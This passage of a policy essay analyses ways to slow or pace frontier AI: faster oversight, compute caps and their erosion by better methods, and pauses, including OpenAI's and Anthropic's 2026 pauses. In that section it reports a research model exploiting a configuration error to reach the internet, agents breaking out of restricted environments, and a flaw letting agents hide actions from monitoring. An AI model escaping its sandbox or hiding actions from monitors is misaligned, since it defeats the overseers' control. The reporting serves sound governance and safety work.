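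Officials can waste time even when no new law is under debate. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a data-centre company and large Nvidia customer, for suspected chip smuggling. Lau and colleagues, citing The New York Times, write that Commerce passed the case to the Justice Department late in 2025, after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents. Commerce says it handled the case properly. On 23 November 2026 it put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist, less than four weeks after the newspaper reported that American intelligence officials considered a former Megaspeed executive a Chinese asset. Those weeks of press attention seem to have achieved more than the previous year of official work.

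Congress can also act when it wants to. In the weeks when the AI bill stalled, both chambers passed a permitting bill of nearly 500 pages, by 62 to 33 in the Senate and 249 to 176 in the House. KUNC's *Bipartisan BAAJA energy bill passes; heads to Trump's desk* (2026) reports that the bill will speed up approvals for data centres and other projects on federal land. It also limits when and for how long people can challenge approvals in court, according to HPPR's *Energy permitting overhaul headed to Trump means faster reviews* (2026). Supporters wanted cheaper energy and housing, and many had no particular interest in AI. The bill still helps companies build AI faster and gives some of their opponents less time to sue.

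### Speeding up the checks instead

Governments could try to speed up oversight instead of slowing AI, but they would gain little if deciding on a rule still took a year and a half. Suppose, as an invented example, that a new rule takes 36 months: 6 to notice the problem, 18 to decide on the rule, 6 to set up an inspectorate and 6 to enforce the rule against the first offender. If AI tools made noticing and enforcing ten times as fast, the total would fall to about 25 months. With AI doubling every 4 months, it would double about six times in that period instead of nine times in 36 months. Keeping the 36-month process but slowing AI to a doubling every 12 months would cut the number of doublings to three, and doing both would cut it to about two.

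Jordan Fisher's *Liberty by Design* (2025) has the most ambitious plan for noticing problems faster. Fisher would give Congress AI as strong as the president's and as much total computing power. Automated inspectors would read everything the executive branch's AI systems receive and produce. At AI companies, an auditing system would check how developers train their models and, if it found nothing wrong, erase its memory of what it saw. That could address the concern about commercial secrets that led Anthropic to redact METR's evidence. Parts of the plan could start now, without a slowdown, since legislative staff can already use AI to read documents.

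The rest depends on Congress, which would have to pay for the computers and pass laws giving its inspectors access. Fisher also wants people to verify the first auditing systems while humans still build AI, so that each trusted system can check the next. He thinks the deadline may be very soon. Slowing automated research would push it back.

Enforcement is harder. *Liberty by Design* would let Congress cut off payments for the executive's computing power if it found that the executive had acted unconstitutionally, and warns that a month's delay might allow the equivalent of years of damage to democracy. Congress, with two chambers and 535 members, rarely does anything contested in less than a month. It could let a few leaders order the cutoff or have a rule trigger it automatically, but whoever controlled the cutoff could then disable much of the government.

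Legislatures can save time by making some decisions in advance. *Radical Optionality*, by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, recommends rules that take effect only when a stated trigger occurs and definitions that an agency can update. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model on which it built its best one. Changing the threshold would have required a new bill, whereas a regulator with the power to update it could have done so much sooner.

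Winter and Bullock oppose heavy regulation for now, but they want governments to spend almost without limit on staff, information and testing so that they can regulate well if they ever need to. Some of this preparation is cheap and quick. For example, a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to email the government every few months. But the rule never took effect after Trump revoked the order behind it, so a new administration can quickly undo this kind of preparation.

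Their plan is also slow. They say the necessary institutions will take years to build, while Bullock writes that AI might have extremely serious effects on national security within two years. If both estimates are right, governments that start today will not be ready in time. Winter and Bullock argue for starting sooner and reject a treaty against developing the most advanced AI as bad policy, partly because authoritarian states would carry on. That is a serious objection to a slowdown by democracies alone, but it doesn't reduce the time regulators need for training.

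They are more careful about government power than many people who want governments to prepare. They deliberately leave out broader emergency powers, citing the Department of War's attempt to punish Anthropic over a contract dispute. They would also ban officials from using AI systems that do badly on tests of refusing illegal orders. This ban would do more to prevent a coup than most of their other proposals, but only if it took effect before the army bought its robots.

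The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, offers 23 recommendations for managing automated AI research. It wrote them in response to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help develop ways to "pace" such research. The recommendations include at least $84 million a year for CAISI, mandatory transparency about automated research, and a data centre built so that outsiders can verify what happens inside it. IFP chose measures that should be worth having even if the danger turns out to be small, and tried to avoid regulatory apparatus that people would be likely to misuse.

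Like Forethought, IFP worries that a widening gap between internal and public models could concentrate power. Transparency would help people notice that gap. To close it, IFP would set thresholds in advance and encourage any company that crossed one to move computing power and staff from the riskiest research to safety work or wider use of existing AI. This would be a narrow, conditional slowdown, so much of IFP's proposal prepares for slowing AI rather than being an alternative to it. IFP also asks how long policymakers would have to choose a response if progress stays exponential, but doesn't answer.

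Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI needs slowing at all. *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, recommends resilience, which means preparing society to absorb shocks by protecting the free press, rewarding people who find security flaws, encouraging competition and having several regulators instead of one. Narayanan and Kapoor reject policies that restrict powerful AI to a few organisations, because these would increase market concentration and leave everyone relying on a single line of defence.

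Kapoor and Narayanan also think that organisations adopt AI slowly, since companies have to build products, change how people work and satisfy regulators. These delays probably do apply to an army that has to buy and test thousands of robots, but they apply much less to a developer that uses its own model to plan or hack. They themselves say that an attacker doesn't have to wait for slow organisations to adopt AI.

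Resilience is attractive for anyone who fears concentrated power, because it relies on many institutions and gives no single one control. It also depends more than any other approach on governments acting through ordinary politics. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government is bad at this, after decades of adding procedures and veto points. When they wrote in 2026, they had yet to see concrete federal action even on transparency and audits, which both sides of the AI debate support. Resilience also mostly helps societies recover. If one group has taken irreversible control of the state, the newspapers, courts and rival companies meant to drive the recovery may no longer be able to do so.

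A slow legislature can still be an effective check if others have to wait for its decision. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* argues that because Congress cannot foresee every choice involved in government AI, it should require the executive to get congressional approval before certain high-risk deployments. If Congress took a year to decide whether the army could use a new system, the army would have to wait a year. Research and commercial AI could continue at full speed. But Congress would first have to pass the requirement, and the president could veto it to avoid having his or her own plans delayed.

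## How would a cap on computing power work, and how long would it hold?

A compute cap makes developers wait without requiring anyone to judge how people will use AI. A regulator only has to know how many operations a company's chips perform, or how many chips it has, which is simpler than deciding whether an army should have a particular system. But the cap becomes less effective over time, because researchers keep finding ways to achieve the same capabilities with less compute.

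### Why compute is the usual point of control

Computing power is easier to track and restrict than methods or data, because it depends on physical chips, and the largest data centres use as much electricity as a city. People can carry a method across a border in their heads, and a thief can copy a dataset without the owner noticing. Nvidia designs most of the advanced AI chips on the market, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them. Carlsmith considers this narrow supply chain a significant source of leverage for anyone trying to restrain AI.

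Compute is also easy to count. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) notes that inspectors can measure it through operations per second, memory and the links between devices, and that only a few companies have enough for the most advanced models. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) quotes earlier work stating that compute correlates with a model's abilities and that regulators can measure it early. The correlation matters because more capable models are likely to have dangerous abilities that nobody has seen in existing ones, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) points out.

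A cap on computing power is easiest to enforce while a handful of companies own the chips, but people who want power widely held worry about that concentration.

### Four ways to write the limit

The most familiar kind of limit applies to a single training run, in which a model learns from data. A common rule of thumb is that a run takes six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) multiplied by the number of word fragments the model learns from. A model with 500 billion parameters that trains on 20 trillion fragments would take about 6 × 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25. Neither law forbids a larger run, but a cap could use the same measurement. 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips working at 40% of their rated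 speed would take about a month to complete a run of 10^26 operations.

The developer normally reports how much computing power a run uses, since it plans the run. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests government approval before large runs and usage reports from data centres. The usage reports would give regulators a second set of numbers to compare with the developer's.

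A cap on the computing power used in each training run doesn't limit the total a developer uses. A developer can train a dozen models just below the cap, use a large model to generate training data for a small one, or run a finished model for longer on each question. It can also use as much computing power as it likes on experiments. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) warns that delaying only the training runs creates a "software overhang", in which better methods accumulate unused until somebody approves the next run. A legislature would then see two quiet years followed by a sudden jump, when it needed steady progress it could follow.

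A limit on operations per period also covers experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) gives the example of 10^21 operations a month. One H100 running at full speed would reach that in less than twelve days, so a limit for a large company would have to be far higher. The cloud company that rents out the chips could count the operations, or the chips could count their own and stop at the limit. But a count does not show what the operations were for. It also misses chips without counters, and a developer could split its work among several companies, each with its own limit.

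Regulators could instead limit the hardware that anyone may own or use. They would add up the rated speeds of a company's AI chips, tracking the chips through a central registry and built-in location verification. Barnett's example is a limit of 5,000 trillion operations per second, enough for five H100s or sixteen of the older A100s.

The United States now has something close to a hardware cap for Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* describes a Commerce Department rule of 16 November 2026 that requires suppliers to get a licence before sending chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. A data centre that will not answer questions about its customers comes under suspicion. The rule does not yet cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company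 can still rent chips in Virginia. ChinaTalk also doubts that Commerce will enforce the rule.

A hardware limit also does not stop anyone willing to wait. In a year, 760 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed would perform about 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for extra duties on a model.

More than two dozen researchers proposed a stricter hardware rule in October 2026. Two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, describe it in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and, for perhaps ten years, would make chips that can only run existing models. Regulators could then watch a few factories instead of thousands of computing jobs, although the training chips already in data centres would need separate controls. Holliday adds that the new chips could block any unapproved model. Whoever granted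 the approvals would then decide which AI everyone else could use.

The newest variant limits the share of a company's compute that goes into AI research. The company can buy as many chips as it likes but must use most of them for something else, usually serving customers. It logs how many hours its chips spend on each purpose, and an outside auditor checks the logs. The obvious weakness is that somebody has to decide what counts as research. The permitted amount of research also grows with the company's total compute. If a company cut research from 66% of its compute to 15% but doubled its total compute every year, it would regain its original amount of research compute in a little over two years. It would still be doing much less research than it could have without the limit.

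### How better methods wear a cap away

Algorithmic progress weakens all of these limits. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year, a developer with a fraction s of the compute used to train a model can match that model after ln(1/s) ÷ ln(g) years. Carlsmith uses a 2024 estimate that the compute needed halves every eight months, which makes g about 2.8. Other estimates of g are about 3, about 6, and between 16 and 60.

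| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to match with 10% of the compute | Time to match with 1% | Chips needed after two years for a run that first took 100,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2.8 times | 2.2 years | 4.4 years | 12,500 |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 11,100 |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 2,800 |
| 16 times | 0.8 years | 1.7 years | 390 |
| 60 times | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 28 |

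After two years at the lower rates, inspectors could still concentrate on large data centres. At the highest rate, they would have to look for rooms with 28 chips, which would require much more surveillance.

Even the lower rates are fast for a legislature. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, a law that takes 39 months, as the AI Act did, would come into force with a limit about 35 times looser than its drafters intended. A regulator that could update the limit would keep up, but developers would then lobby it every year.

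The highest rates probably cannot last. If the computing needed fell 16-fold each year, a training run of 10^26 operations would take only about 10^20 after five years. That is two or three times Barnett's estimate of the computing used in the experiments behind the Transformer, the 2017 design that today's language models are based on. Such rates are more believable over a year or two, while followers can copy proven methods and train on a stronger model's answers.

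These times apply only if the follower's supply of chips stays the same. If the follower doubled its compute every year while the compute needed fell threefold, it would catch up as fast as in the row for 6 times.

They also assume that the frontier stands still, which a compute cap does not guarantee, because the leader can use better methods too. If everyone has the same methods, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute will reach the old frontier in about two years, but by then the leader will have moved ahead and will still have ten times as much compute. Erosion therefore gives more people access to a fixed level of ability. That may be enough if the danger is that only one company has AI good enough for hacking or planning a coup, but it does not close the gap with the leader unless something else holds the leader back. The gap may widen if the leader keeps its best methods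 secret, since methods matter more when nobody can buy more compute.

Algorithmic progress could also be faster than in the past, given the acceleration METR measured at Anthropic. If its speed doubled, each year would bring two years' worth of progress, so a threefold yearly fall would become ninefold and every waiting time would halve.

### Would a cap slow the research too?

Researchers usually test an idea by training models with and without it, and an idea that helps a small model may fail in a large one. AI systems that do research also need chips to run on. A cap on computing power could therefore slow the research progress that makes the cap less effective over time.

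Barnett tried to estimate how much compute new ideas require. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to dangerous AI development, so he had no obvious reason to understate what caps can do. He listed 36 innovations in pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training) that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading models that anyone can download. For each, he used the original paper to estimate the total operations in its experiments and the speed of the hardware.

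Many of the experiments used very little computing power. The Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no operations to test, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and didn't need a full training run. But some of these needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a method for spreading the training of one model over many chips, required the equivalent of about 50 H100s. A tight limit on hardware would have blocked it, even though a limit on total operations would have allowed it.

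Barnett then counted how many of the innovations would have been possible under different caps. Limiting researchers to the compute that trained GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half, as would a limit of eight H100s. He concludes that "compute caps alone are unlikely to dramatically slow AI algorithmic progress" and probably need to be combined with legal restrictions on research. He also doubts that American export controls on chips will do much to slow rival countries' discovery of better methods.

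Barnett did not measure how much each innovation helped, so half of the innovations may not amount to half of the progress. Suppose the blocked half had produced half of the gains, and the compute needed would otherwise fall by a factor of three each year. It would then fall by a factor of only 1.7 a year, and a developer with a tenth of the compute would need 4.2 years to catch up instead of 2.1. If the blocked half had produced three quarters of the gains, catching up would take more than eight years, even though half of the innovations had survived.

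Barnett's estimate of the compute used in this research is too low because it omits several things. He counted only the experiments in the published papers, leaving out failures, later tests on larger models and the earlier work behind each idea. He could not include secret methods from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and he left out the later stages of training, where much recent progress has come from. But researchers under a cap would waste less compute. They could run smaller experiments, stop the unpromising ones sooner and keep their chips running for longer. Barnett thinks they might also turn to ideas that work well with little compute, which would make the cap easier to evade.

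However, Barnett found that the number of operations used to develop an innovation grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), leaving aside innovations that took almost none. If the trends continue, a typical innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 operations. A cap at that level might slow research noticeably, but it would be 10 to 100 times below what the largest developers were already using in 2025.

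Regulators could also measure the result of training instead of the compute that goes into it. *AI #196*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI has published figures on how its models' perplexity after pretraining has improved over time, and has suggested using them to pace development. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. It would reflect gains from better methods, which a count of chips misses. But the developers would take the measurements themselves, and a model can become much more useful after pretraining without its score changing.

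### The AI Futures Project's plans for American companies

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what "pacing" AI would mean in practice, and warns that politicians will turn to a flawed version unless someone works out a better one. The AI Futures Project published three attempts at a better version between August and November 2026. All three mainly aim to prevent AI from escaping human control, but their rules would also affect who holds power.

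The first, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, came out shortly after the July letter from AI company employees. Its simplest rule would make companies spend all their compute on serving outside customers, which amounts to a pause because no frontier training could continue. A longer-lasting rule would require at least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Auditors with extensive access inside each company would check the figures. Companies would also have to agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data, because otherwise the compute spent on customers could still support research.

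Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, since many projects do both. The Project would therefore require companies to publish the results and most of the code from the safety share of their compute. A company that used this compute to get ahead would pay the full cost and then have to give its competitors the benefit. The rule is also attractive for the distribution of power because it passes some of the leaders' knowledge to everyone else. The Project would begin with a safety share of about 5% and raise it once the arrangement worked.

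Instead of these minimum shares, a rule could bar companies from using a model for AI research until at least nine months after it finished training. The Project expects that the public would then usually get a model before its developer could use it for AI research. Developers usually have newer models than the public does, and the rule would partly reverse that. But it would cover only AI research, so executives could still use their newest model for hacking or political strategy from the first day.

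The Project's ideal rule would limit risk directly. Outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to stay below, for example, 1% a month. This would let a careful company move faster than a reckless one. It would also let a hostile government pressure the assessors to punish a company it disliked, and the company would struggle to prove bias. The Project argues that compute rules are safer in this respect because they apply to all frontier companies equally. An official could still take a bribe to ignore a violation, but a false compute figure is easier to expose than a biased opinion. For anyone worried about concentrated power, this is probably the best argument for compute rules.

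In November, Lifland, who works at the Project, argued that companies should start by disclosing how they use their compute. An auditor would have to confirm that the visible chips were doing what the company reported and that there were no hidden ones. He thinks nearly every kind of slowdown needs this, including those whose rules never mention compute, because a company can use unmonitored chips to break almost any rule.

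Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, added a cap to the disclosures a week later. In their example, a company cuts the share of its compute spent on making models more capable from 66% to 20%, and raises the share that serves customers from about 20% to about 50%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They do not think a year is enough, and want governments to use that time to agree on something more durable.

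Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, the fuller version of the proposal on its website, suggest that each company make a disclosure every two weeks. It would include descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had classed as unrelated to capabilities. The disclosures would start in the safety plans that California already requires and later move to financial filings or another channel where lying has legal consequences. They admit that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but think extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company could use 21% of its compute for research under a 15% cap without anyone being sure that it had broken the rule.

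Disclosures could help journalists and legislators even without a cap. A company that suddenly moved half of its chips from customers to internal work would have to explain why. But the categories reflect the Project's concern with AI research. A 15% cap on capabilities research would not stop a company from using thousands of AI agents to run a secret political campaign, since that work would not make its models more capable. The August rule would limit the campaign because it reserves 95% of compute for customers and published safety work.

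### Who gains from which cap

A single ceiling on training runs restrains only the developers rich enough to exceed it. Smaller companies can keep growing until they reach it, which narrows the gap between them and the leaders. The gap narrows less if the leaders may keep models they trained before the ceiling. Suppose the best existing model took five times the permitted compute. If the compute needed to match it fell by two-thirds each year, competitors could not legally do so for about a year and a half.

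A regulator that sets budgets of operations or chips has to decide how much each company gets. Equal budgets would favour small companies, but would give large ones a reason to split up. Governments often find it easier to base quotas on past use, because that upsets existing businesses least. If three companies used 60%, 30% and 10% of the compute and a regulator cut each company's use by half, their relative positions would stay the same and a new company would get nothing. Selling the quotas would let newcomers in, but only those that could outbid the incumbents.

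Licences also favour companies with lawyers and a record of dealing with the government, and they give officials a say over who competes. Under its November rule, the Commerce Department will review applications case by case, and ChinaTalk notes that the rule lists no factors for deciding them. A domestic cap that worked this way would let an administration reward its friends.

A cap on the share of compute used for research leaves the largest company with the most research compute. Under a 15% limit, a company with a million chips could use 150,000 for research, while one with 50,000 could use 7,500. The cap would hit start-ups without a product hardest, because they would have no customers to whom they could devote 70% of their compute. Exempting small companies would solve that and give them a chance to catch up. The cap would also make more AI available to the public. In Larsen and Dean's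 example, customers would get more than twice as much compute as before. This would spread the use of AI widely but could also tie more customers to the existing leaders.

A cap that binds only the leading country's companies would shrink that country's lead. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage over China in AI compute at about nine to one. If American companies cut research from 66% of their compute to 15% while Chinese companies stayed at 66%, the American advantage in research compute would fall to about two to one. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* predicts that the United States would lose part of its lead under such limits, but probably not all of it, because each further step in ability takes several times more compute and China is short of chips.

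## What can pauses achieve, and when should one start and end?

A compute cap lets development continue below a limit, while a pause stops some development altogether. A pause is easier to explain to voters than a limit of 10^25 operations, but someone has to decide when it starts and ends. Its effect on power depends most on who stops.

### Who stops and who carries on

Suppose one company is six months ahead of its nearest rival and stops training for four months. If the rival continues at the same pace, the leader will restart only two months ahead. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes this as burning a lead and finds it relatively attractive, because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself once a rival catches up. It also shrinks the leader's advantage without giving anyone new authority. But such a pause may have to be short, since Bostrom thinks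 the leader is only a few months ahead. The leader also keeps its existing models, so a pause in training would not stop its executives from using the best of them in secret.

Dropping out means staying stopped even after rivals overtake the company. Carlsmith gives several reasons why a company might do this, including a refusal to risk destroying humanity even if someone else may do it anyway. The company could still publish safety research, and nobody would have to enforce its decision. But dropping out can concentrate power. Suppose the leader is one month ahead of the second company, which is five months ahead of the third. If the leader drops out, the second company goes from trailing by a month to leading by five, with one fewer competitor able to keep it in check.

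An industry-wide pause on all training would keep every company in its current position. A pause only on models stronger than the best existing one would let followers catch up, so it would do more to spread power. If the companies agreed on the terms among themselves, the leaders would have a reason to prefer the pause on all training. Competition authorities might also question an agreement between rivals to hold back their products.

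Carlsmith thinks a shared pause may be more stable than people assume. In his example, a country expects a 50% chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. If the rival is rushing, the country has a strong reason to rush too. If the rival is going slowly, rushing would add 40 percentage points to the risk, so both may prefer to wait. But Carlsmith acknowledges that someone who doesn't believe in the danger might rush whatever anyone else does. So might someone who wants power enough to accept the danger. A voluntary pause is therefore least likely to restrain these people, although they most need restraining.

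A law can stop companies that would rather continue. It preserves domestic companies' leads over each other, although foreign rivals can catch up. Holden Karnofsky (2023), who then worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, compared a law with an executive order in *We're Not Ready*. He guessed that an American law against training runs larger than those of the day's best models would probably be good if the public broadly supported it, even with weak enforcement at first. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if enforcement was patchy, research continued and the next president was likely to overturn it. An executive order also concentrates power in the president, who can usually grant exceptions to it alone.

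The most dangerous exception to a pause is one for national security. Bostrom warns that it would push AI work out of civilian companies and into the military, where there would be less democratic oversight and a greater risk of a coup. The gap between companies might stay the same while the gap between the government and everyone else grew. A treaty that banned all new frontier systems, including military ones, could avoid this if the parties could verify it, but countries outside the treaty and covert projects in member countries would gain ground. Bostrom also describes a more modest deal in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres are idle. That would preserve the gap between the two countries, and each government would still control its own companies.

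### The company pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. In August it announced a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. This was the first time it had paused any development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The halt covered only the latest models OpenAI intended to release, and the company used it to strengthen and test the isolated environments where it trains them. Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer, but smaller-scale training and evaluations continued, as Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety* reported. OpenAI later wrote in *Path to Astra* that it restarted the large run on 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after the restart.

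The September pause was broader but even shorter. A research model had exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. For those 11 days, OpenAI's own staff also lost some access to its strongest models, which a pause in training alone would not have achieved.

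OpenAI's executives decided when to stop and when to resume. They announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had published weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems from a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

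Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and had paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. It still finished training two more models between August and October, the period METR's review covered. An outsider who heard only that both companies had paused might have assumed a much broader halt.

Rivals kept releasing models. In August, Meta released Muse Glimmer and xAI released Grok 4.6, according to the Hindustan Times and 9to5Mac. During OpenAI's 11-day pause, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, as Reuters and 9to5Google reported. Companies prepare such launches well in advance, so the timing doesn't show that anyone sped up because OpenAI had paused. The effect on the race was probably small anyway, because OpenAI's two pauses totaled 25 days and it didn't stop completely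 during them. If AI capability doubles every four months, a rival that kept going would gain about 15% on a company that made no progress for 25 days.

These pauses gave engineers time to find and fix security flaws. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. That is a lot to achieve in 11 days, but no legislature could pass a law in that time, and a court would struggle to schedule a hearing.

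Under its earlier Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic might therefore use a lead to pause, but it no longer promises to drop out of the race. Karnofsky had hoped in 2023 that such policies would build wide agreement on pausing under certain conditions, and that governments would treat them as a minimum for regulation, but no government had made the pledge law by the time Anthropic dropped it.

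### Calls for a coordinated pause

In the July letter *Pacing the Frontier*, AI company employees asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". IFP identifies three claims behind the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that building the option to slow down is a good response. The letter justifies none of them in detail, and its request is broad enough to cover many policies. Under IFP's definition, "paced" research might still advance much faster than AI does today.

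The letter's request is about the speed of automated research and does not mention who should hold power during a slowdown. IFP does discuss power, but calls the risks from a widening gap between internal and public models speculative.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. Resident evaluators could also help limit power if they were allowed to examine how executives use unreleased models. None of the three proposals, as ANI reported them, directly restricts how executives use those models.

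Industry coordination is harder to assess. In August, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that it was important to start building tools to coordinate the pace of AI development across companies and countries, according to Fortune. A company that pauses without such tools has to trust competitors it cannot inspect. But the tools might also let a handful of executives set the pace of a technology that affects everyone. A legislature that was ready could set the terms instead.

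### Starting too early or too late

Bostrom worries that if a pause starts too early, people will conclude it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would do more good. This objection was stronger in 2023 than after the Hugging Face break-in, which gave legislators a concrete incident to investigate. Carlsmith expects political will to grow as AI affects more people's lives and evidence of its dangers accumulates.

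Waiting for that political will has its own risk. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments that eventually want to restrain AI will still be able to. He considers a plan in which states would ban training runs above a compute limit, move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips and restrict research that would make the limit useless. They would also have to verify each other's compliance. People could keep using existing models, as long as none was catastrophically dangerous.

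Barnett applies that label to a model that could cause a catastrophe itself, help to build one that could, or be modified to do either. Governments would have to act before anyone trained such a model, because training is much easier to control than use. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. The leading downloadable models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Once a dangerous model exists, its owner cannot prove to a rival state that every copy is gone.

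He finds fifteen ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and sorts them into four groups.

| What goes wrong | How it could happen | Can governments reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| They lose track of chips | Smuggling, secret stockpiles, more chip factories, tampering with monitors | Difficult, except for tampering |
| Compute limits stop working | Training across many small sites, better methods, failed limits on research | Difficult or almost impossible |
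| Someone builds a dangerous model | The model stays with its developer, leaks, or spreads by itself | Almost impossible |
| Politics turns against restraint | Dependence on AI, company lobbying, refusal of inspections, war | Sometimes |

These problems make each other worse. For example, better methods make every untracked chip matter more. If AI systems can do the research themselves, tracking human researchers no longer shows whether research has stopped. Barnett also expects companies to gain political influence as they grow, and to lobby against restraint with the help of persuasive AI.

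Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and nobody knows before a model is trained what it will be able to do. A government might therefore not realise it was waiting too long until it already had. Barnett concludes that governments should prepare early, even if they don't want to pause yet. They could locate existing chips, require new ones to report their location, develop ways to monitor data centres and make developers disclose what their models can do. He also recommends more diplomacy between the United States and China.

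The argument for preparing is persuasive, because most of these steps are a small burden compared with losing the option to pause. But it doesn't establish that a pause should begin now. Some of the dangers may also develop slowly. Barnett himself says that new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature. He also says that tracking new chips is considerably easier than finding those already sold.

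But his advice would make power less evenly distributed. He wants governments to keep chip production concentrated and limit direct sales to small buyers, who would instead rent computing power from large cloud companies. That would make a future pause easier to enforce, but it would also leave more people dependent on a few companies that could raise prices or cut them off. Barnett classes the growing influence of AI companies as reversible, which may be too optimistic if a company gains enough influence to block the laws that would reverse it.

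For safety reasons, Bostrom prefers a pause near the end of development. He expects safety research to speed up once researchers can test a finished system and use it in their work. The gains would later shrink as they solved the easier problems. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards highly capable AI and be prepared to slow down before deploying it fully.

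That could be the worst time to pause if the concern is concentrated power, because the leader would have an extraordinarily capable system to itself for the whole pause unless outsiders controlled its use. Researchers would learn less from an earlier pause, but the leader would also have a less capable system it could abuse.

The best time to start a pause meant to preserve checks on power is therefore probably before anyone has AI that could help with a coup, and while a legislature or regulator has specific work to finish. For example, a pause could begin when a bill on military AI has passed one chamber and still needs the other. That is earlier than Bostrom would choose for safety, and it gives up the advantage of studying a finished system. Anyone who cares about both safety and checks on power might want two shorter pauses instead of one long one.

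### When another year stops being worthwhile

How long to wait under Carlsmith's rule depends on whose interests count. His 0.75% yearly risk of death comes from about 60 million deaths a year among 8 billion people, and his 0.1% yearly risk to civilisation comes from an assumed 10% per century. Someone who cares only about people now alive should wait another year if that cuts the risk from AI by more than about 0.75 percentage points. For someone who cares mainly about the long-term future, a cut of more than 0.1 points is enough.

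The case for continuing a pause depends on how much waiting still lowers the risk, not only on how large the risk is. If the risk is stuck at 20%, there is no reason to wait, but there is if it is 5% and falling by two points a year. The harm done by waiting also matters, and it can change. Better medicine would reduce it, and a rising danger from engineered viruses would increase it.

Bostrom considers only people now alive and is less patient. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and would have about 1,400 if superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Since 3% of 1,400 is 42, building it immediately would slightly raise their life expectancy even with a 97% chance that it killed everyone. That compares building it now with never building it. When people can wait for the risk to fall, his simplest model gives the best delay as

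t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

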